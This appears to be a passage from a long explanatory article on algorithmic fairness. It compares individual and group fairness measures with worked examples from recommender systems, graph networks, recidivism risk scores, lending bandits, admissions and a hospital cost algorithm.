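| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.262 | 0.088 | 0.799 | 0.255 |

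Measured by standard deviation (the "spread" columns), Llama's results are more equal across individuals and less equal across groups. This is mostly because Llama's recommendations are worse, so more users cluster near zero. The Gini coefficient divides by the average, and on that measure Llama's results are less equal for both individuals and groups. Across all three data sets, the system with the lowest Gini coefficient for individuals also had the lowest for groups.

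The full rankings agreed less well, and Rampisela and colleagues found no individual measure that consistently ranked the eight systems in the same order as any group measure. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), which revisits the study, concludes that the fairest model for groups may not be the fairest for individuals. The study compares existing systems, though, and leaves for future work how improving one kind of fairness affects the other.

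Evidence from Twitter suggests that differences between groups tended to be larger on days with more inequality between individuals. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, followed 174,600 American users through 2021, using 269 million tweets and public voter records. For each day, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were spread across individual authors, and how much the averages differed between groups defined by gender, race, age or politics. The rank correlation between the two daily measures, which can run from −1 to 1, was as high as 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for pairs such as race and gender. For political affiliation, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

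Ghosh and colleagues recommend the individual measure as a possible stand-in when a company has no demographic data. They also give a toy example of how it could mislead, in which transfers inside each group lower the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.21 but don't change the difference between the groups. Their correlations were stronger for a group measure measured in raw likes and retweets, which may rise on any day when a few tweets go viral, and weaker for one based on the ratio between the lowest and highest group averages. A correlation across days also doesn't establish that reducing one kind of inequality would reduce the other.

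### Graph networks

The closest thing to a direct test since Jin and colleagues comes from work on graph neural networks, which make predictions about people partly from their links to others. In *GRAPHGINI*, Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) state that optimising individual fairness alone may cause disparity between groups. Their comparison includes InFoRM, which penalises a model for treating similar people differently and sums the penalty over pairs of people. The table shows results for one common type of network before and after adding InFoRM.

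| Data | People | Individual unfairness (thousands) | Disparity between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by age | 30,000 | 39.0 → 2.4 | 1.32 → 1.46 |
| Income, by race | 14,821 | 369 → 196 | 1.29 → 1.36 |
| Pokec-n, a social network, by age | 66,569 | 952 → 230 | 6.90 → 6.62 |

Sirohi and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other types of network. Individual unfairness fell in all nine cases. Disparity rose in five of them, once by only 0.01, and fell in four, including all three on Pokec-n.

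"Disparity" has an unusual meaning here: the ratio between the two groups' levels of individual unfairness. A value of 1 means that the model is equally consistent inside each group. Because this measure does not compare selection rates, Sirohi and colleagues acknowledge that an employer who hired all the men and none of the women could count as fair to groups. The results support the narrower claim that pushing for consistency overall can leave one group with less of it than the other, as one would expect when consistency is averaged over pairs.

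To remedy this, the earlier method GUIDE and Sirohi and colleagues' method both add a separate term for groups. They brought the ratio to between 1.00 and 1.13 in every case and cut individual unfairness further than InFoRM did. On the network in the table, Sirohi and colleagues' method kept accuracy at 0.68 on Credit, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 on Income and to 0.74 on Pokec-n. *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (2024) instead seeks group fairness together with individual fairness within each group. This avoids much of the conflict because it no longer compares people across groups, so two similar students from A and B could have different chances without breaking the rule.

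Jin, Rampisela, Ghosh, Sirohi and their colleagues all used the group sizes already in their data. Their studies therefore don't measure how often the size effect matters in practice, although the arithmetic behind it is certain.

In 2026, researchers have mostly used the index to report inequality that group measures miss. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compares groups with other measures, then adds the index's within-group part for the Adult and public health coverage data sets. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) applies both the within-group and between-group parts to the exposure that recommender systems give providers, and checks whether the ranking of methods changes with α. This check matters to a regulator who wants to set a limit, because a system could pass at one value of α and fail at another.

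## What happens when one rule is fitted mostly to the larger group?

A small group can also lose out under the original similarity condition, which applies to every pair of people. If the similarity metric ignores group membership, two people with the same features are at distance zero, so the rule must treat them the same whichever group they belong to. When a feature predicts benefit in one group and lack of benefit in the other, the shared rule that helps the most people is the one that fits the larger group.

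### A feature that means opposite things

Suppose the district has 500 places in a summer course for 900 students in group A and 100 in group B. Half of the students in each group have some feature x. The course helps only A students who have x and B students who lack it. So 450 students in A and 50 in B would benefit, as many as there are places.

Separate rules for the two groups can reach all of them. A shared rule can only set one chance, p, for students with x and another, q, for students without it. There are 500 students of each kind, so filling 500 places means that p + q = 1. The number of students helped is

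450p + 50q = 50 + 400p

which is highest when p = 1 and every student with x gets a place.

| Rule | Selected, A / B | Helped, A / B | Students helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 500 |
| Best shared rule (p = 1) | 50% / 50% | 50% / 0% | 450 |
| Shared rule with p = 0.75 | 50% / 50% | 37.5% / 12.5% | 350 |
| Equal lottery (p = 0.5) | 50% / 50% | 25% / 25% | 250 |

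Every row satisfies statistical parity. The two groups have the same mix of features, so the earth mover's distance between them is zero and any shared rule selects both at the same rate. The best shared rule still wastes all 50 of B's places. A check for equal opportunity would reveal this, because every A student who would benefit gets a place, while no B student who would benefit gets one.

If students with and without x are 1 apart on the metric, a slope limit of 1 allows the best shared rule, a limit of 0.5 allows p = 0.75, and a limit of zero allows only the lottery. Lowering the limit therefore narrows the difference in benefit. The difference arises earlier, when the district gives up separate rules and adopts a metric that ignores group.

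Group size determines which group loses under the best shared rule and how many fewer students are helped if the district corrects this with a lottery. With 500 students in each group, every shared rule helps 250 students, so the district can switch to the lottery without helping fewer. With 510 students in A and 490 in B, the best shared rule helps 255 students, none of them in B. The gap in benefit between the groups is as wide when A has 51 percent of the students as when it has 90 percent. Closing the gap by lottery means helping 5 fewer students at 51 percent, 200 fewer at 90 percent and 245 fewer at 99 percent.

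Bonus points would move all B students up the list together, but those with x would still rank above those without it, which is the wrong order for B. Group budgets like MetaCUB's would leave the same error if one model still ranked the students within each group.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, analyse a case in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. Linear rules add up weighted features. The most accurate one that ignores group is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Even a linear rule that uses group membership cannot do better than chance in both groups at once. The paper defines the "cost of coupling" as how much worse a single rule can perform, in the worst case, than separate rules of the same type for each group.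 It proves that this cost is at least 25 percentage points of error for linear yes-or-no rules and for decision trees of limited size. A tree with no size limit avoids this loss because it can branch on group first.

### Risk scores that leave out sex

A feature rarely has opposite meanings in two groups, but it often predicts less strongly in one of them, or the groups' baseline rates differ. Men and women leaving prison are a well-studied example. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released from US federal prisons in one year, 35,136 men and 5,157 women. Within three years, 46.8 percent of the men and 31.4 percent of the women had returned to federal custody or had a new arrest. The combined rate was 44.8 percent. A tool that assigned this rate to everyone would understate men's risk by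 2 points and overstate women's by 13.4. With equal numbers of men and women, it would understate men's risk and overstate women's by 7.7 points each. For violent offences, the three-year rates were 18.9 percent for men and 5.5 percent for women, and the combined rate of 17.2 percent was more than three times the women's rate.

Actual tools use criminal records and other features, which account for part of this difference but often not all of it. According to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) tested the PCRA, a federal tool that does not use sex as an input, on 14,310 offenders. It predicted new arrests well for both sexes, but at any given score men were about one and a half times as likely as women to be arrested again, and more than twice as likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Among people rated "moderate"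 risk, 52 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women reoffended. Skeem and her co-authors caution that their study was among the first of its kind and may not generalise to state prisons or other tools.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found the same pattern in COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10, using data from Broward County, Florida. Fewer than 50 percent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference held across all scores. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore hold some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a rule that took account of sex could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. In the COMPAS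 analysis in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), most of the errors about women occur at high scores and most of the errors about men at low scores.

The reoffending rates in the Florida data are less certain than the difference between the sexes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects an error that put too many reoffenders into the widely used version of the data. After the correction, reoffenders outnumber other defendants from a score of about 6.9 rather than 5.3. Both percentages at a score of seven are therefore probably too high.

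The size of the problem varies by place and tool. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) examines a pretrial score that also ignores sex. In its Kentucky data, men reoffended only slightly more often than women with the same score.

Some authorities, including Wisconsin and the federal prison system, now score men and women separately. The federal tool, PATTERN, has two scales for each sex, one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending. It also helps to allocate credit towards early release. Eligible prisoners earn this credit by completing programmes, and those in the two lower risk categories earn an extra five days for every 30 days they take part. At their last assessment, 81 percent of women and 52 percent of men were in those categories on the general reoffending scale.

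### Separate models or one pooled model

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, calculate how much separate models can help. They find the lowest error rate a group-blind rule can achieve for the group it serves worst, then subtract the lowest that separate rules can achieve. In the summer course example, the two groups' error rates under any group-blind rule add up to 100 percent, so the worse one is at least 50 percent. Separate rules make no errors, so the benefit of splitting is 50 points. This is the maximum, because a group-blind rule that tosses a coin for each person has an expected error rate of 50 percent in each group.

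Their bounds imply that splitting helps most in this situation, when two groups have similar features but those features relate differently to the outcome in each group. It helps little when the relationship is the same in both groups. It also helps little when the groups' features barely overlap, because a flexible model can then use the features to distinguish the groups and treat them differently anyway. When splitting helps, a group-blind rule cannot match it, even with more data or a more complex model.

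Separate models never do worse for any group than a single shared model if data is unlimited, but they can when data is limited, because a model trained only on a small group's records may overfit, or fit chance patterns that don't hold beyond those records.

In their 2017 paper on decoupled classifiers, Dwork and colleagues used 45 public data sets to compare a linear model that could not see the sensitive attribute, a linear model that could, and a separate model for each group. In each data set, an arbitrary yes-or-no attribute stood in for the sensitive one, and both groups had at least 100 records. When each separate model learned only from its own group, the single model that saw the attribute did much better on a number of data sets. The separate models improved when each also learned from the other group's records at a reduced weight. They then lowered the error on many data sets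 and raised it on far fewer.

They also trained models to recognise pictures of people in suits, using 462 pictures of men and only 44 of women. The pooled model and the separate models were both 94.5 percent accurate. One of the women among the pooled model's ten most confident predictions was wearing a tuxedo, which is more typical of the men. The researchers offer this as an anecdote, and it suggests how a model could favour members of a minority who resemble the majority without any change in overall accuracy.

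The obvious groups may not be the best ones to separate. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that finds its own groups and trains a model for each. The test is whether people do at least as well as they would under a pooled model and would not prefer another group's model. On a data set of arrests, dividing people by a combination of race, sex and age gave better models than dividing them by a single attribute chosen in advance. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. These tend to learn a simple pattern that suits the majority, so the method sorts the training examples into easy and hard ones and trains separate final layers on each. The hard examples include a higher proportion of minority cases.

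### Objections to separate rules

A student from group A without x who misses out on the summer course can complain that a student from group B without x got in. Similarity-based fairness is meant to support this complaint. Corbett-Davies and Goel would reply that the two students are alike in the wrong respect. They want decision makers to treat equally risky people alike, which for COMPAS would mean treating a woman who scores seven like a man who scores five.

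Many people are uncomfortable with basing predictions on group membership. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 American graduates what a tool for predicting reoffending should use as inputs. Of these, 91.5 percent supported using criminal history, 35.5 percent age, 17.5 percent sex and 6 percent race. So a tool that leaves out sex matches what most of them want, even though it may overstate women's risk. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) argues that adding group membership to a model can usually correct the error, but that the result may not be socially or politically acceptable. Using group membership may also be unlawful in some fields, such as hiring.

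Dwork and her co-authors raise further objections to their own method. A decision maker could discriminate on purpose by combining separate rules with a badly chosen goal. The definition of a group may be ambiguous, and membership is less clear-cut than a yes-or-no entry in a database. It is also unclear how far to subdivide groups. PATTERN scores men and women separately, but its general scales still overpredict reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people of both sexes relative to white people. A separate scale for each combination of sex and race would need enough data on every combination, and the 2019 releases included only about 100 Asian women.

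### How much a small group's data can reveal

The typical error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of people it is based on. If half of all students benefit from a course, an estimate of that share from 900 students is typically off by 1.7 percentage points, and one from 100 students by 5 points, about three times as much.

This makes it hard to tell whether a small group needs its own rule. Suppose the course now benefits 55 percent of group A's students with x and 45 percent of those without x. The district tries the course on everyone once, then gives future places to whichever kind of student, with x or without, benefited more often.

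| | Chance that a rule fitted to B alone favours the wrong kind of B student | Chance that a pooled rule does |
|---|---|---|
| B follows the same pattern as A | 16% | under 0.1% |
| B follows the opposite pattern | 16% | over 99% |

Pooling helps Group B in the first case and hurts it badly in the second. With only 100 students, the district often cannot tell which case applies.

Dwork and colleagues express the choice as a pair of guarantees. With n records in total and n_B from group B, the error of the rule chosen for B exceeds the best possible error by at most

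- c / √n_B, if the rule learns from B's records alone
- c / √n + (A's share of the records) × Δ, if it learns from everyone's

Here c depends on how many rules the model can choose from, and Δ is the largest possible difference between the two groups in how much better one rule is than another. With 900 records from A and 100 from B, pooling adds 0.9Δ to B's error but only 0.1Δ to A's. It also cuts the first term from c/10 to c/32 for B, while A's barely changes. Pooling can therefore help or harm B much more than A. Until B has enough records of its own, including A's records at a reduced weight gives a better guarantee for B than either pooling fully or using B's records alone.

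Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the same trade-off with a formula for a group's error:

error ≈ σ² / (group's records)^p + τ² / (all records)^q + δ

The first term falls as the group supplies more records, the second falls as the total number of records grows, and δ remains however much data there is. The powers p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink. For separate models, τ is zero.

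If the groups are equally hard to predict, the formula implies that the sample minimising average error over the whole population overrepresents the minority. When p is 1 and the population is 90 percent A, the best sample of 1,000 records has 750 from A and 250 from B. Compared with a 900/100 sample, this lowers the first term by 60 percent for B, raises it by 20 percent for A, and lowers its population average by 20 percent.

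When nobody can collect more data, the usual remedy is to give the small group's records extra weight. If B makes up 10 percent of the population but only 2 percent of the records, each B record counts five times. The weighted total is then right on average, but in a set of 1,000 records it depends heavily on 20 people. Rolf and colleagues found that extra weight can help, but that the make-up of the data affected accuracy more consistently.

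Some groups are too small to check. In *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), an audit of 4,020 recidivism cases, only 33 people were Asian or Native American. One was an Asian woman, and there were no Native American women.

The allocation itself can also limit what the data reveal. Under the best shared rule in the original summer course example, all 450 selected A students benefit and none of the 50 selected B students do. The district's records would suggest that the course doesn't work for group B, because no B student without x ever took it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study this problem in lending, where a lender learns whether people repay only if they get a loan. If a model fills in the missing outcomes, the measured gap between groups in the share who would repay is

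true gap + (A's rejection rate × A's prediction error) − (B's rejection rate × B's prediction error)

where the prediction error is the average predicted outcome minus the average true outcome among those rejected. In the summer course, half of each group would benefit, so the true gap is zero. Suppose the model predicts that no rejected student would have benefited. This is correct for A, but for B it is wrong by −1, since all 50 rejected students would have benefited. The measured gap is 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × (−1), or 50 points in A's favour. Using only the people who were selected is no safer, because a test of equal opportunity on them always finds a gap of zero.

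### Equal treatment until the evidence is clear

Merit-based individual fairness responds to scarce data with equal treatment, which Joseph and colleagues turn into an algorithm called FairBandits. In the simplest version, a lender sorts applicants into k categories, treats everyone within a category as interchangeable, and makes one loan per round:

1. Each category starts with an estimated repayment rate of 50 percent and a confidence interval from 0 to 100 percent.
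2. In each round, the lender finds the category whose interval reaches highest.
3. The lender links to it every category whose interval overlaps its own, every category whose interval overlaps one of those, and so on.
4. The lender picks one of the linked categories at random, with equal odds, and makes the loan.
5. The outcome updates that category's estimate and narrows its interval.
6. Any category that is no longer linked drops out for good.

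The interval extends on either side of the estimate by

√( ln( (π(t + 1))² / 3δ ) / 2n )

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of loans to that category, and δ is the permitted chance that any interval is ever wrong. If δ is 5 percent, this comes to about 3/√n after 1,000 rounds. A category with 900 loans has a margin of 10 points, and one with 100 loans has a margin of 30.

Joseph and colleagues construct cases where this caution takes about k³ rounds. Neighbouring categories in these cases differ by as little as 1/(3k), or not at all. Telling two of them apart takes on the order of k² loans to each, and the lender has to spread loans evenly over all k categories in the meantime.

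Group size does not appear in the model, because every category supplies one applicant in every round. A group of 100 people could not do that for long. After 100 rounds with two categories, each would have about 50 loans and a margin of 37 points, so the lender could distinguish them only if their estimates were 73 points apart. If loans went to the groups in proportion to their size, the lender would need about 1,900 loans to establish a true difference of 20 points between groups of equal size, and about 4,700 if one group received a tenth of the loans.

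A long period of equal treatment keeps the lender from rejecting the small group after a few bad loans, but if the group's members are in fact the better borrowers, they have to wait longer for the lender to recognise this. Once the intervals separate, the lower category gets no more loans, so the gap goes from zero to its maximum. Here, more data can widen a gap under merit-based fairness, but this happens later when the minority is smaller.

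A small group's wide interval can also affect other groups' odds. Suppose two large categories have estimated repayment rates of 80 and 50 percent, with margins of about 10 points, and a small one has an estimated rate of 65 percent, with a margin of about 30. The large categories' intervals do not overlap, so the lender knows which is better. But both overlap the small category's interval, so all three must have equal odds.

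In the fuller version of the model, the lender also sees each applicant's features and learns a separate function for each population. Joseph and colleagues consider this natural, since coaching can make SAT scores a weaker guide in one group than in another. Merit-based fairness therefore permits treating the same features differently in different groups, which a group-blind metric forbids. In the summer course, it would allow places for students in A with x and students in B without it. However, the functions can be hard to learn. If quality is a weighted sum of features, the number of rounds needed grows manageably with the number of features, but if quality depends on meeting every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no previous default, the number can grow exponentially.

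A guarantee that holds only on average can also miss unfairness to people who rarely appear in the data. The definition in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) therefore requires that, with high probability, the learner never favours a worse option over a better one, in any round or for any combination of features, however rare.

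## Who decides which people count as similar?

The results so far take the similarity metric as given, but someone has to define it. Dwork and colleagues expected a metric to express society's best current judgment and to stay open to revision. They mentioned colleges that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants. Binns builds on that suggestion and argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, but clash when people apply them without first asking where a disparity comes from.

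### One pair of applicants, two metrics

Rosa and Tom both scored 1500 on the SAT. Tom belongs to group A, and Rosa belongs to group B, whose average score is 100 points lower. A college gives applicants with 1500 a 40 percent chance of a place, and every further 10 points adds 2 percentage points, so an applicant with 1600 has a 60 percent chance. The college also uses this rate as its fairness limit, so two applicants' chances may differ by at most 2 percentage points for every 10 points between their scores. For simplicity, assume that every applicant scores high enough to have some chance.

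This rule leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. The college could close it by adding 100 points to every score in group B. Whether that is unfair to Tom depends on the metric used to decide which applicants are similar.

| Rule | Chances, Rosa / Tom | Group gap | If the metric uses raw scores | If the metric adds 100 points in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 40% / 40% | 20 points | Met | Met for this pair |
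| 100 points added in B | 60% / 40% | 0 | Broken: no difference allowed | Met: 20 points allowed |

On raw scores, Rosa and Tom are identical, so the college has to choose between equal selection rates and treating the two of them alike. On the adjusted metric they are 100 points apart, and the rule that equalises selection rates is fair to both. The raw-score rule is unfair on this metric, because Rosa counts as the equal of an applicant from group A with a score of 1600 but has a 40 percent chance of admission, compared with 60 percent for that applicant.

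The earth mover's bound gives the same result for whole groups. If B's scores are simply A's shifted down by 100 points, the groups are 100 points apart on the raw metric, which allows a gap in selection rates of up to 20 percentage points. On the adjusted metric the distance is zero, so any rule that satisfies the condition must select both groups at the same rate.

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a college would like to judge, such as an applicant's grit, from what it can measure, such as a score on a self-reported grit survey. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. They consider a rule fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar outcomes. This can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the construct space.

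The college therefore has to assume something about how the two spaces relate. It can assume "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measured distances between people are very close to the real ones. Or it can assume "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have similar abilities, so a difference in their measured scores comes from biased measurement. Friedler and colleagues show that a decision maker can guarantee individual fairness only under the first assumption. If measurement can be wrong by 100 points, two equally able applicants may look 100 points apart, and the college's limit would let their chances differ by 20 percentage points. In their account, non-discrimination between groups needs the second assumption.

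For each belief about the cause of a disparity, Binns pairs an individual fairness measure with a group fairness measure. A college that attributes the disparity to people's own choices can use the raw metric or equal calibration, which means that students given a 70 percent chance of graduating do so equally often in both groups. A college that attributes it to unjust structures can use the adjusted metric or equal selection rates. The familiar conflict between individual and group fairness pits the raw metric against equal selection rates, which reflect opposite beliefs. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason, as in the dispute over COMPAS, where one side wanted equal calibration and the other wanted equal false positive rates.

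On Binns's account, group and individual fairness share an egalitarian aim, based on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through circumstances they did not choose. An individual metric can express this view as easily as a group measure can. If two applicants have the same exam mark but one took the exam in a second language, the metric can rate that applicant as stronger. Similarly, a bank that learns its clerks gave men more time to repay might correct women's repayment records before comparing applicants. Under either kind of measure, a man could still complain that he lost a loan to a woman with a worse uncorrected record, but to succeed he would have to show that the correction was mistaken.

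*The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2021), a later version of Friedler and colleagues' paper, still maintains that group and individual notions of fairness reflect fundamentally different goals. Its disagreement with Binns is narrower than it seems, because both papers hold that beliefs about the world determine which measure is suitable. The difference is that Binns also counts the adjusted metric as a form of individual fairness.

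The truth usually lies between the two assumptions, as when coaching explains only part of a difference in marks. The college would need to know how large that part is, which Binns concedes is difficult to establish, both empirically and politically. An adjustment based on group averages also misjudges individuals. Rosa would get the 100 points even if her parents had paid for coaching, while applicants in A who had worked night shifts through school would get nothing. Adjusting for coaching and work directly would fit the egalitarian aim better, but the college would have to collect information about both.

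### The trouble with writing a metric

Fleisher doubts that a metric can settle such questions, and compares two universities to show why. One trains an admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' SAT scores to offset possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Its metric might treat a white applicant with a score of 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250.

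Both universities can write a metric that their own system satisfies. Both treat race as a relevant difference, and the idea of similarity doesn't explain why one use of race is worse than the other. People have to make that judgment before they write the metric. Philosophers have long objected, similarly, that Aristotle's maxim to treat like cases alike gives no guidance until someone decides what makes cases alike.

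The best reply is that a metric combines many such judgments, and applying the slope condition then reveals violations that nobody had noticed. Fleisher finds this promising, but points out that it makes individual fairness a tool for applying moral judgments rather than a definition of fairness. A school district can accept this, since it needs a workable check more than a definition.

Several researchers have tried to get similarity judgments from people by asking experts how alike two applicants are, or whether a pair of decisions looks unfair, and fitting a metric to the answers. This works if the judges' errors are random, because random errors cancel out. Suppose each judge's estimate of the distance between two applicants is off by about 50 points at random, and every judge also underrates group B by 30 points. Averaging 100 judges cuts the random error to 5 points but leaves the 30-point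 bias unchanged. Fleisher argues that implicit bias is systematic in this way, so a learned metric could build it into the standard meant to detect it. This is one reason he recommends using group criteria as well.

Another option is to let a machine-learning model find the features that best predict the outcome, and to count people as similar when they match on those features. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this second model then needs its own fairness test. If that test uses another similarity metric, someone has to choose that metric too. Several models may also predict equally well from different features, and each would yield a different metric. Letting applicants choose among the metrics, as Dwork and colleagues tentatively suggested, doesn't help much, because an applicant who is optimistic about race relations might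 pick one that cannot detect racial bias. Ben-David and colleagues report that researchers in many studies use the model's own output layer as the metric, a cruder method that mostly justifies the model by its own predictions.

Fleisher's most abstract objection is that for some decisions no accurate metric exists. An admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cannot decide. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, and the committee still cannot decide, which seems reasonable. Let d be an applicant's distance from the ideal student:

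1. The committee's first indecision implies d(Bridget) = d(Claire with 1300).
2. Its second indecision implies d(Bridget) = d(Claire with 1320).
3. Claire's application has improved, so d(Claire with 1320) < d(Claire with 1300).

No numbers satisfy all three statements. Fleisher concludes that values such as diversity and intellectual achievement cannot always be traded against each other at the fixed rate a metric requires.

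One solution is to treat indecision as a near-tie. If Bridget's distance is 0.30 and Claire's falls from 0.31 to 0.29 after the retake, a threshold of 0.015 for indecision reproduces all the committee's judgments. This fails if the committee notices every 20-point improvement but would still be undecided between the two after Claire gained 60 points. Three noticeable improvements would change Claire's distance by more than 0.045, but her distances before and after would both have to be within 0.015 of Bridget's, and so within 0.03 of each other. For such cases, Fleisher suggests a partial ranking, in which some pairs have no order, though it would limit decisions less tightly than a metric does. Group measures avoid this problem because they only require knowing who belongs to which group, but membership can be contested too.

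Eva would apply the principle of similar treatment to groups instead of individuals. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the tutoring district, B's base rate is 33 points above A's, so its average predicted need should also be 33 points higher. This criterion doesn't require anyone to compare individuals, but it relies on accurate records of who had the predicted quality, and Eva sets aside unfairness in how those records came about.

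### What the condition permits even with a good metric

Even with the right metric, the college could reject every applicant and still meet the slope condition, as in Fleisher's example. One response is that rejecting everyone is unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher replies that fairness usually requires treatment that people could not reasonably reject, and that a rejected applicant could correctly call the decision unfair. Even if he is wrong about the word "unfair", the condition still permits a plainly impermissible decision.

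Rejecting everyone hurts both groups, but Räz (2023) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that someone can also target one group without violating individual fairness. This is possible because the condition stops outcomes for similar people from moving apart, but doesn't stop them from moving closer together or changing order.

Take a hiring model that already satisfies the condition, with scores from 0 to 100. The two groups have the same average score, and 20 percent of each group scores above 50. The band from 40 to 50 contains 20 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, spread evenly. Räz describes two manipulations:

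- **Local contraction:** everyone in the band gets a score of 40, and everyone above it loses 10 points.
- **Folding:** the order within the band is reversed, so that 41 becomes 39 and 49 becomes 31, and everyone above the band loses 20 points.

Neither the contraction nor the folding ever moves two people further apart. Folding works as it does on a strip of paper, where points on the same side of a crease keep their distance and points on opposite sides move closer together. Under the contraction, group A loses an average of 3 points and group B loses 5, which opens a gap of 2 points. Folding doubles the losses to 6 and 10 points and the gap to 4. It also puts the best applicants in the band below the worst.

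The manipulation needs a range of scores in which one group is overrepresented. It also harms members of the other group, and how many depends on group size. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, the range holds 180 from A and 60 from B, so the manipulator hurts three members of A for every member of B. The gap in averages is the same as it would be with equal groups, but a larger majority makes the scheme worse for anyone who cares about the majority's members. Räz thinks that contractions could also arise innocently, for example when a company normalises its scores.

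A badly chosen metric can remove the protection. Suppose the data include fingerprints or photographs, so that no two people have identical records, and the metric sets the distance between any two people with different records at 1. Every rule then satisfies the condition, because two chances can never differ by more than 1. Räz takes this to refute Binns's claim that individually fair models still generalise about people, since no two people share a record. But under this metric, Rosa would have no grounds for complaint however she was treated.

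### What an applicant can point to

Ben-David and colleagues define individual fairness in terms of grounds for complaint. They imagine a student who is rejected by one university and later graduates with distinction from another, which suggests that the first university made a mistake. The student has a much stronger case for unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. In their account, fairness always involves a comparison, so rejecting everyone would be a different kind of wrong. This puts them at odds with Fleisher.

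For a standard to count as individual on this definition, the treatment of a small set of people must be enough to prove a violation, whatever happens to everyone else. Two people are enough for the similarity-based and merit-based standards. Equal selection rates fail this test because decisions about other people can remove a violation. If a college admits 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 1 of 10 from group B, then admitting 3 of 10 additional applicants from B makes both rates 20% without changing any earlier decision.

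The framework also covers a standard that needs no similarity metric. If higher values of each feature make an applicant stronger, a college could agree never to reject someone whose features are a weighted average of admitted applicants' features. With two features, such as marks and attendance, each violation involves at most four people, with the rejected applicant's features lying in the triangle formed by those of three admitted applicants.

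The original similarity condition does not meet their requirement that a standard identify who was treated worse. It shows that Rosa and another applicant were treated differently, but not which of them has grounds to complain, and a person in court has to show that they were harmed. Once a standard identifies the mistreated person, a researcher can count how often members of each group are mistreated. Every case in the resulting group measure could still be traced to particular people.

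How to measure unfairness between similar people is less obvious. If 100 near-identical applicants compete for one place, the 99 who are rejected have a complaint, so unfairness looks almost total. But the unfairness is only 1 percent if it is measured by the share of decisions that would have to change to remove it. That change would take the place away from the one person who has it, which is levelling down and helps nobody.

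This emphasis on particular people supports the strongest defence of similarity-based fairness. Suppose the district gives 25 of its tutoring places to needy students in B, then moves one of those places to a B student who would pass anyway. B's selection rate stays the same. The share of its needy students who get tutoring falls from 50 to 48 percent, which an auditor would probably ignore. In a group ten times as large, the same swap would lower the share by only 0.2 points. But the student who lost the place can point to a similar student who kept one. Eva replies, correctly, that error rates would expose such swaps if there were many of them, but that does not help a student who is the only victim.

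Fleisher's objection about moral judgments partly supports the second part of the defence, which is that someone who writes a metric has to state which differences count, and others can then dispute the statement. A college that only reports its selection rates need not explain how it compares any two applicants. But this advantage depends on people examining the metric, and a model can contain one that nobody has thought of as a metric.

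### Patients ranked by cost

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for care programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

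The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. In effect, two patients counted as alike if their care was likely to cost the same, and the algorithm applied this standard consistently. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to have similar costs, so the score was also well calibrated for cost. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on tests such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Care for a Black patient cost about $1,800 less per year than care for a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because of unequal access to care.

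Comparing selection rates would not have revealed this bias. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the data but 17.7 percent of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients, and by that measure alone the system appeared to favour them. Base rate tracking would not have revealed the bias either if the auditor had used cost as the outcome. The researchers found it by comparing the two groups on illness, which the algorithm was not predicting.

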